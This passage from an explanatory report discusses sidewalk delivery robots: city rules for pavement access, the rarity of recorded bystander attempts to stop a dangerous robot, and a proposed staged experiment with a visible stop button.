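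A city can shift some of this burden back to the company. It could limit the number of robots on narrow pavements, require them to wait away from dropped kerbs and tactile paving, and charge the company each time city staff rescue a robot. It should also ask disabled residents to test the routes before the service starts. Pennsylvania, by contrast, defines delivery robots as "pedestrians", which appears to give them the same rights on the pavement as human pedestrians.

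### Few attempts to stop a dangerous robot

People in these studies often stopped robots, usually by standing in front of them out of curiosity or by accident. There are few records of anyone trying to stop a robot because it was causing a danger. In the closest case, a cleaning robot at the airport got caught in a crowd leaving a plane, and a supervisor, who was an operator rather than a bystander, drove it away by hand.

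This may be because the robots rarely put anyone in serious danger. In San José, they had some close calls with people, cyclists and dogs but hit nobody. The Kiwibot in Pittsburgh weighed only about 15 kg without cargo and travelled at up to 6.4 km/h.

Observation is also a slow way to study rare emergencies. The recordings and observations in San José, England, New York, Sydney and the airport total about 56 hours. If the need for an emergency stop arose once every 1,000 hours, researchers would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing one.

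Researchers could learn more by staging a dangerous situation. A hidden operator could drive a slow robot against an empty pushchair and keep the robot's wheels turning, with a stop button in plain view. On some days, the button would have a label inviting anyone to press it. The researchers could count how many people pressed the button, pulled the robot away or walked past, and then ask those who walked past whether they had failed to notice the robot, misunderstood it or thought it was none of their business.
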